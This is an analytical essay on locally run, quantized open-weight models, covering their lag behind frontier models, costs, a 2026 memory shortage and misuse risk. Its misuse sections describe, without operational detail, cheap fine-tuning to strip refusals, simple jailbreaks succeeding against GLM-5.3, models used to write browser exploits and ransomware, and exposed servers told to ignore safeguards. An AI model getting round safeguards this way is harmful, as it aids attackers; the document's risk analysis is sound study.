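In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one top gaming card trailed the best models anywhere, known as the frontier, by 6 to 12 months. The card was the RTX 5090, which Epoch priced at under $2,500. The estimate had three steps:

1. Work out the largest model that fits. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per weight, which is typical of 4-bit files, plus 6.6 GiB (7.1 GB) for the KV cache and 2 GiB for overhead. This gave a limit of about 40 billion weights, or 28 billion for the older RTX 4090.
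2. Find the best open models below that limit at each point in time, and collect their published scores.
3. Fit one straight line to the top scores of these models over time and another to those of the frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a mix of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
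| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's 32-billion-weight EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, for example, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, only slightly more than Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had scored 20 months earlier. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could the model's size, since a small model can store fewer facts.

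Rounding to 4 bits probably adds to the lag. Epoch set its size limit for 4-bit copies but used published scores, which testers usually measure at full precision. The frontier score on GPQA-Diamond rose by about 2 points a month between mid-2023 and mid-2025, so a copy that loses 2 points to rounding is about another month behind.

Epoch's allowance for the KV cache, by contrast, leads it to underestimate how large a model fits. A model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 needs only 1.1 GB to cache 8,192 tokens at 8 bits. With a cache of that size, the RTX 5090 could hold more than 50 billion weights.

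### The lag of open models of any size

A different lag is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whatever hardware they need. It concerns only the first of the four conditions and matters most to companies, governments and people who rent servers. The home lag already includes it, so adding the two would count it twice.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average from January to May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher outright. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

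The true gap may be larger, according to Epoch, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot tune for, and because closed labs do not always release their best models. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

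Epoch's May 2026 table also allows a rough update of how far home models lag behind the frontier, because it includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. At 4.5 bits per weight, that model takes up about 20 GB and fits in the memory of an RTX 5090.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Memory for weights at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | closed |
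| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | closed |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 144.9 | 20 GB |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 201 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | 66 GB |

OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen's score ten months before Qwen's release, so by this measure models that run at home were at least ten months behind the leading models. That lag is within the range Epoch found in 2025 and gives no sign that the gap has closed. But the estimate is based on one model, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and a 4-bit copy at home may do slightly worse than the hosted version.

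### Why models that fit at home keep improving

The biggest change is in the small models themselves. In Epoch's 2025 data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2024, and a DeepSeek model of the same size scored 61% ten months later.

That model learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a method often called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how well this works at different sizes, using an earlier set of models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

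| Model | Weights | AIME (maths) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A gaming card can hold the 32-billion-weight copy, which keeps most of R1's ability. The smallest copy, which would suit a cheap phone, keeps less than half.

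Quantization determines which of these models fit. Under Epoch's assumptions, an RTX 5090 can hold 40 billion weights at 4 bits but only about 11 billion at 16 bits. The best model with fewer than 11 billion weights in Epoch's 2025 data scored 63% on GPQA-Diamond, 11 points below EXAONE 4.0. With scores rising 2 points a month, home users without quantization would have been about five months further behind.

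More memory also helps, but less. Going from the RTX 4090's 24 GB to the RTX 5090's 32 GB raised Epoch's limit by about 40%.

People can run newer models at home only if developers keep publishing weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta has wavered between open and closed releases. Closed labs could also keep their strongest models from the public, leaving other developers with weaker models to learn from.

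### What people gain from a local model

Supporters of local models usually name four benefits: privacy, offline use, no fee per request and independence from a provider.

A local model can answer without sending the prompt to anyone, so no provider can store or leak it. The app around the model may still upload data, and an agent that searches the web reveals what it is looking for. A phone with the weights in memory can also run the model offline, such as on a plane. People can keep using a model they have downloaded even if the provider raises its prices, withdraws the model or closes their account.

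These benefits matter little if the answers are bad. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million single requests. Roughly half were real prompts to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. The other requests had known answers.

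| Model | Weights at 4.5 bits | Requests answered well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 GB | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 GB | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 GB | 71.3% |
| Best of all local models for each request | – | 88.7% |

The researchers' headline figure of 88.7% counts a request as answered if any of the models got it right. No user could achieve that rate in practice, because a user does not know in advance which model will be right. Even guessing does well by this standard, since if 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

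On the ChatGPT prompts, the best single local model did at least as well as Qwen3-235B 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% on the reasoning problems. So someone whose computer has enough memory to run that model can get good answers to most everyday questions. A phone that can hold only a 4-billion-weight model gives good answers to about half of the full set of questions, which is harder than everyday chat. The main results cover only single questions, not agents that work through long tasks.

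Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the best local model answered 23.2% of requests in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The machines changed too, from a card with 24 GB of memory to a Mac with 128 GB, so comparing models of about the same size is a fairer measure of progress in the models. Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 model, answered 48.7% of requests, and Qwen3-8B answered 57.5%, a gain of about 9 points in about a year.

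### What sharing a machine saves

Running a model locally can be expensive even without a fee, because a home user buys a whole machine and leaves it idle for most of the day. A provider keeps its machines busy and serves many customers with each read of the weights.

Suppose a $2,500 RTX 5090 lasts three years and draws 500 watts while generating, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. LMSYS measured 205 tokens per second on this card with gpt-oss-20b for one user. Suppose also that a home user generates text for one hour a day, while a provider serves 32 users at once for 12 hours a day and gets 18 times the output per second, the gain LMSYS measured on the DGX Spark with another model.

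| | One user at home | Shared by 32 users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 205 | 3,690 |
| Tokens in three years | 0.8 billion | 175 billion |
| Card, per million tokens | $3.09 | $0.014 |
| Electricity, per million tokens | $0.14 | $0.008 |
| Total, per million tokens | $3.23 | $0.022 |

The shared card is about 150 times cheaper per token. A real provider also has to pay for buildings, staff and more expensive cards, and wants a profit, but it could add a lot to the price of each token before matching the home user's cost.

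Someone who already owns the card for gaming pays only for electricity, at 14 cents per million tokens, and may well save money if the provider charges more than that. But most people use few tokens. Ten 500-token replies a day come to 5.5 million tokens in three years, which would cost the provider 12 cents to generate at these rates, too little to justify buying a $2,500 card.

Data-centre hardware also used energy more efficiently in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. With one user each, NVIDIA's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max. Serving 64 users together multiplied the efficiency of cloud hardware by a further 11 to 20. If the two gains can be multiplied, the data centre gets 18 to 46 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as the M4 Max.

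The same researchers also simulated a system that sends easy requests to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, where 16 users share each pass. With a router that picks correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. The researchers attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models, not to the Macs. A provider could run the same small models in its data centre and probably save more, so the result supports using small models more than it supports running them locally.

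### The memory shortage of 2026

The RTX 5090 price in this comparison is from August 2025. Memory has since become much more expensive because AI data centres compete with phones and laptops for the same factory capacity. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for working memory and flash (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

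TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from working-memory chips rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, although part of the increase may reflect a shift towards the more expensive memory that AI chips use. Phone makers' memory and flash costs rose similarly, by over 300% in a year, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

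Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) gives figures from the research firm Omdia. In phones under $400, memory's share of component costs rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 59% in the first quarter of 2026. In phones under $100, it reached 64%. Omdia forecast in July that sales of phones under $400 would fall 22% in 2026, while sales of more expensive phones would grow.

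Sales have since fallen across the market. Phone shipments in the third quarter were 22% lower than a year earlier, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC's December forecast, as Gangwar and GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) report it, implies the following:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
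|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | 180 million |

In June 2026, Omdia forecast a decline of 0.9% for 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone market shifts towards premium devices* (2026), whereas IDC now forecasts a decline of 12.6%.

Laptops are also getting more expensive, and Gartner (2026) predicted in February that the cheapest class of PC would disappear by 2028. For now, laptops may be the cheapest way to run a fairly capable model. Gangwar mentions holiday offers of laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500. If weights can fill three quarters of that memory, such a laptop can hold a model with 21 billion weights at 4.5 bits per weight.

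### Local AI in poorer markets

Phones under $150 make up nearly 60% of the market in Africa and 30% in India, according to IDC (2026). Manufacturers are giving up this part of the market. Popal and colleagues report that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and they expect total phone sales in emerging markets to drop by more than 20% this year. Many people will keep their old phones longer, and older phones tend to have less memory and read it more slowly.

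New phones may not have more memory either. Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* describes makers cutting or freezing memory in cheaper phones while still adding it to premium ones. Some flagships have lost memory too. Gibson (2026), in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*, reports that Google raised the price of the Pixel 11 Pro and cut the basic version's memory from 16 GB to 12 GB.

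A phone with 4 GB of memory, half of it free for weights, can hold a model of about 3.5 billion weights at 4.5 bits each. Qwen3-4B, which answered about half of the requests in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study, would be slightly too large. Google's mobile version of Gemma 4 E2B needs only 1.1 GB and would fit, so low-bit formats matter more on such a phone than on any other device. Adding memory has become much more expensive. If memory makes up 64% of the cost of a phone's components, doubling the memory raises the total component cost by 64%.

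A hosted model avoids this problem and needs less memory overall. If 32 people each run an 8-billion-weight model on their own phones, the copies take up 144 GB, while a server needs one 4.5 GB copy, plus a KV cache for each person. The shortage therefore pushes people with little money towards hosted models, including those who would gain most from offline use because their connection is slow or expensive.

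Memory prices are unlikely to fall soon. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that price growth slowed in the last quarter of 2026. But industry sources it cites expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two to three quarters. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028. The cheapest phones may not return even then. Omdia expects production costs for phones under $100 to stay too high for prices to fall much, even if memory gets cheaper.

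## Misuse when no provider stands between user and model

A company that hosts a model can see what users ask and act on it, but no provider can do this when an open-weight model runs on the user's own machine.

| Control | Hosted model | Local copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accounts | The provider can ask who the user is | Anyone with the file can use it |
| Filtering requests and replies | The provider can screen both | The user can switch off any filter |
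| Keeping logs | The provider can search them for signs of abuse | Any logs stay with the user |
| Banning users | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Correcting the model | One update reaches everyone | Old copies go on working |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider can switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies |

A local model whose weights are not open, such as Apple's, keeps some of these controls, including filters and updates.

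### The misuse argument

The argument that local models lead to more misuse has four premises:

1. Capable models fit on hardware that people have at home.
2. Running a model there removes the provider's controls.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the trained refusals.
4. The model gives people abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

If all four hold, some people can do damage they couldn't do before, so harm rises. This last step assumes that a lack of ability held them back, rather than a lack of money, materials or motive.

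### Models that fit at home

A gaming graphics card can hold models about ten months behind the frontier, and gpt-oss-20b fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The first premise therefore holds for models that handle most everyday work well.

The open models that worried security testers most in 2026 are still too large for a gaming card. One of them, GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, has hundreds of billions of weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much hardware and skill that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai, whose staff co-wrote the framework, had an interest in that conclusion.

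Limited memory at home is also a weak barrier to misuse, because people can rent a server. If small models keep improving as they have, one as capable as GLM-5.3 may soon fit on a gaming graphics card.

### What provider controls stop

Losing a provider's controls matters only if those controls work, and their effectiveness differs a lot between providers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an outside test also met little resistance from GLM-5.3.

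In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 through hosted services to attack the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. They described the work as a security exercise but say it otherwise looked the same as a real attack. They spent more than $100,000, and no provider, including Z.ai itself, blocked anything.

A local copy removes little protection against misuse if the person would otherwise use a lax provider, but much more if the alternative is a strict one. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even a lax provider may have payment details and logs that investigators can request after an attack.

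### Removing refusals

The third premise has the best evidence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b close to zero without making the model worse at hard science questions.

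Few users need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one person can publish a copy without them for everyone else to download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Still, a model that no longer refuses requests is limited by its abilities. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models. Phones run smaller models than servers do, so a model without safeguards is less of a worry on a phone.

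### Marginal risk and worst-case tests

A model that never refuses adds little danger if the same help is available from a textbook or another model. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, uses the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what people could do without the new model.

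OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

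They compared the results with three open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. On most of the in-house tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

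Training the model on 264 practice challenges improved its hacking very little, and its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed any scenario without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to find the release acceptable. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. However, they had little specialist data, and an attacker with more might have got further. The study's main limitation now is its age, because open models have improved a great deal in the past 16 months, at least at hacking.

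*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute from July 2026. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the institute needed only a few repeat attempts to get around this.

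Kimi K3, a later open model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leaders. CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

GLM-5.3 went further in tests by Ament and colleagues, breaking into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October using only information that was public when each version came out. Once the test environment was in place, each success took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them. Such attacks used to require a lot of expertise and time, or access to a restricted model, so the fourth premise holds for GLM-5.3. The evidence for models that fit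 on a gaming card is much weaker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Wallace and colleagues both point out a flaw in comparing each model only with those already available. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills. Each can truthfully say it added little, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

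### Evidence from the field

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b to write some of its code while it ran. Infosecurity Magazine noted that ESET had not seen it in any real attack. Two days later, ESET learned that it was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. PromptLock is therefore not a case of criminal use, but it shows that such ransomware can be built with a model that fits on a laptop.

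SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* shows how common uncontrolled copies are. In a 293-day search, two security companies found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that run Ollama and accept requests from anyone online. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of them were in China. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so someone had changed that setting on each of these machines.

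The number in use at any one time was far smaller. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of all the machines ran models that can use tools, for example to execute code. Only 201 had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards, though the scan could not detect every instruction.

These servers let people use a model without paying anyone, opening an account or owning a machine with enough memory to run it. An attacker gets the generated text, and the machine's owner pays for the electricity. The researchers measured how many machines were open to abuse, but not how many people had abused them.

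Most published evidence of real criminal use concerns hosted models. SentinelLABS notes that the big providers have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and break-ins. These reports suggest that many attackers accept some monitoring in return for a better or more convenient model. We can infer little from them about how many attackers use local models, because a provider can only report what happens on its own service.

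Recent events have not settled whether more capable open models increase the total amount of harm. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that can also find and exploit security flaws on its own. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it.

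Lambert's best point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a particular website. The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because they rise when either defenders or attackers find more flaws, and both sides use closed models too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by early 2026, but warns against treating this as proof of safety.

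### What quantization adds to open release

All the controls in the first table disappear once a developer publishes the weights, at any precision. A 4-bit copy of the largest Gemma 4 fits on a gaming card, but someone whose computer cannot hold the 16-bit version can run it on a rented server without any screening. The right baseline for judging the marginal risk of quantization is therefore the same model on a rented server.

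Against that baseline, quantization mainly lowers the cost and removes the rental record. The saving is often trivial. One complete run of PromptLock used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost roughly 70 cents through a commercial service, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The electricity for the same run on an RTX 5090 at home would cost about a third of a cent. The commercial price would deter few people who are willing to commit extortion. Even long attacks cost little on servers. AISI estimates that its 100-million-token network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices.

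The lack of a rental record probably matters more. A rental company usually has a record of who paid and when, even if it never looks at the prompts. When someone runs a local copy, investigators may find nothing outside the user's home except a record of the download, which looks the same as millions of others.

Quantization also makes a model less capable for the attacker. In the study by Dong and colleagues mentioned earlier, 4-bit agents did 10 to 15% worse in realistic applications. An attacker who needs a model to plan over many steps may prefer to rent a server and run a larger model at higher precision. Rounding can also weaken refusals by accident, but that makes little difference to someone who can remove them deliberately.

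SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations it observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit formats, and that Q4_K_M was the most common format even on the big cloud companies' servers. Quantization has therefore helped open models spread among ordinary users and potential attackers.

### The case for open release

The same openness helps people who defend computer systems. They can run a model on their own network, adapt it and show it confidential code without sending that code to another company. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which suggests how much defenders can gain from a capable model. That model was closed, though, so the result supports giving defenders access. Open release gives that access to everyone, including people no company would have picked.

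Open weights also benefit research. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and AISI says this includes work by one of its teams. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims. Most of the safety studies of quantized models described earlier would have been impossible with closed models.

Open weights also spread power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralisation among their benefits, even though it calls their risks fundamentally hard to manage. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without open weights, a handful of companies would decide who may use one and for what. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, communities with few resources can also adapt open models to languages and tasks that large developers neglect.

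The report concludes that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers accept. In 2024, a US government agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew. Judging by the worst-case tests, the case for open weights is still strong for models that fit on a phone or laptop, but weaker for models like GLM-5.3, where the ability to attack software has grown much faster than the safeguards.

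### Testing before release

Developers cannot recall published weights, so they have to find dangerous abilities before release. Testing only the released version is not enough, since attackers can modify it. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss as a worst-case test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing many kinds of modification, including quantization, and propose three outcomes: full release, restricted or staged release, and no release.

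Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Fasano and colleagues could still bypass the safeguards easily afterwards, so the delay did little beyond giving a few selected partners a head start, though Tse and colleagues present it as a good example of staged release. Two weeks is also short compared with the roughly four months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3.

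### Filtering training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. This approach is particularly useful for models that people will quantize, because rounding can restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove by unlearning, but not knowledge the model never had.

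Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering also does not stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. In Wallace and colleagues' hacking tests, most failures came from a lack of general skill, so a model that gets better at ordinary programming and planning is likely to get better at hacking too.

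### Tamper-resistant training

Other methods try to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model, but so far they have not held up well. Tse and colleagues cite an attack that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer method confines certain abilities to separate parts of the model, which the developer leaves out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

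Developers can also publish a filter along with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but it protects ordinary users from accidents and saves app makers from building their own.

### Moderation by model hosts

Most people get open weights from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, which can delete models altered for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier for casual users. Determined users can find the file elsewhere or get it from someone who has already downloaded it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on the original model often don't carry over to altered copies that users upload. Quantization makes removal harder because volunteers may publish a single altered model in a dozen file formats.

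### Rules based on training compute

Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

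Training compute does not track how much memory a model needs. Training takes about 6 operations per active weight per token, three times as many as running the model, because it also involves calculating gradients. The table applies this to three hypothetical models, each trained on 16 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵? | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
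| Dense, 5 billion weights | 4.8 × 10²³ | no | 10 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Mixture-of-experts, 117 billion weights, 5 billion active | 4.8 × 10²³ | no | 234 GB | 66 GB |
| Dense, 117 billion weights | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | 234 GB | 66 GB |

The law treats the first two models the same, although one fits on a phone and the other needs a large desktop. The last two need the same memory, but only one is above the threshold. Quantizing a model after training changes the memory columns but not the operation count.

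This is a flaw only if the purpose is to control what people can run at home. The threshold is meant as a rough indicator of capability, and memory would be a worse one, because a 4-bit copy is nearly as capable as an original four times its size. Distillation is a more serious problem, because a distilled model's training compute may greatly understate its ability.

Such rules also do not apply to the volunteers who make most quantized copies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, people who modify a model have a provider's duties only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and rounding the weights to 4 bits would rarely do that.
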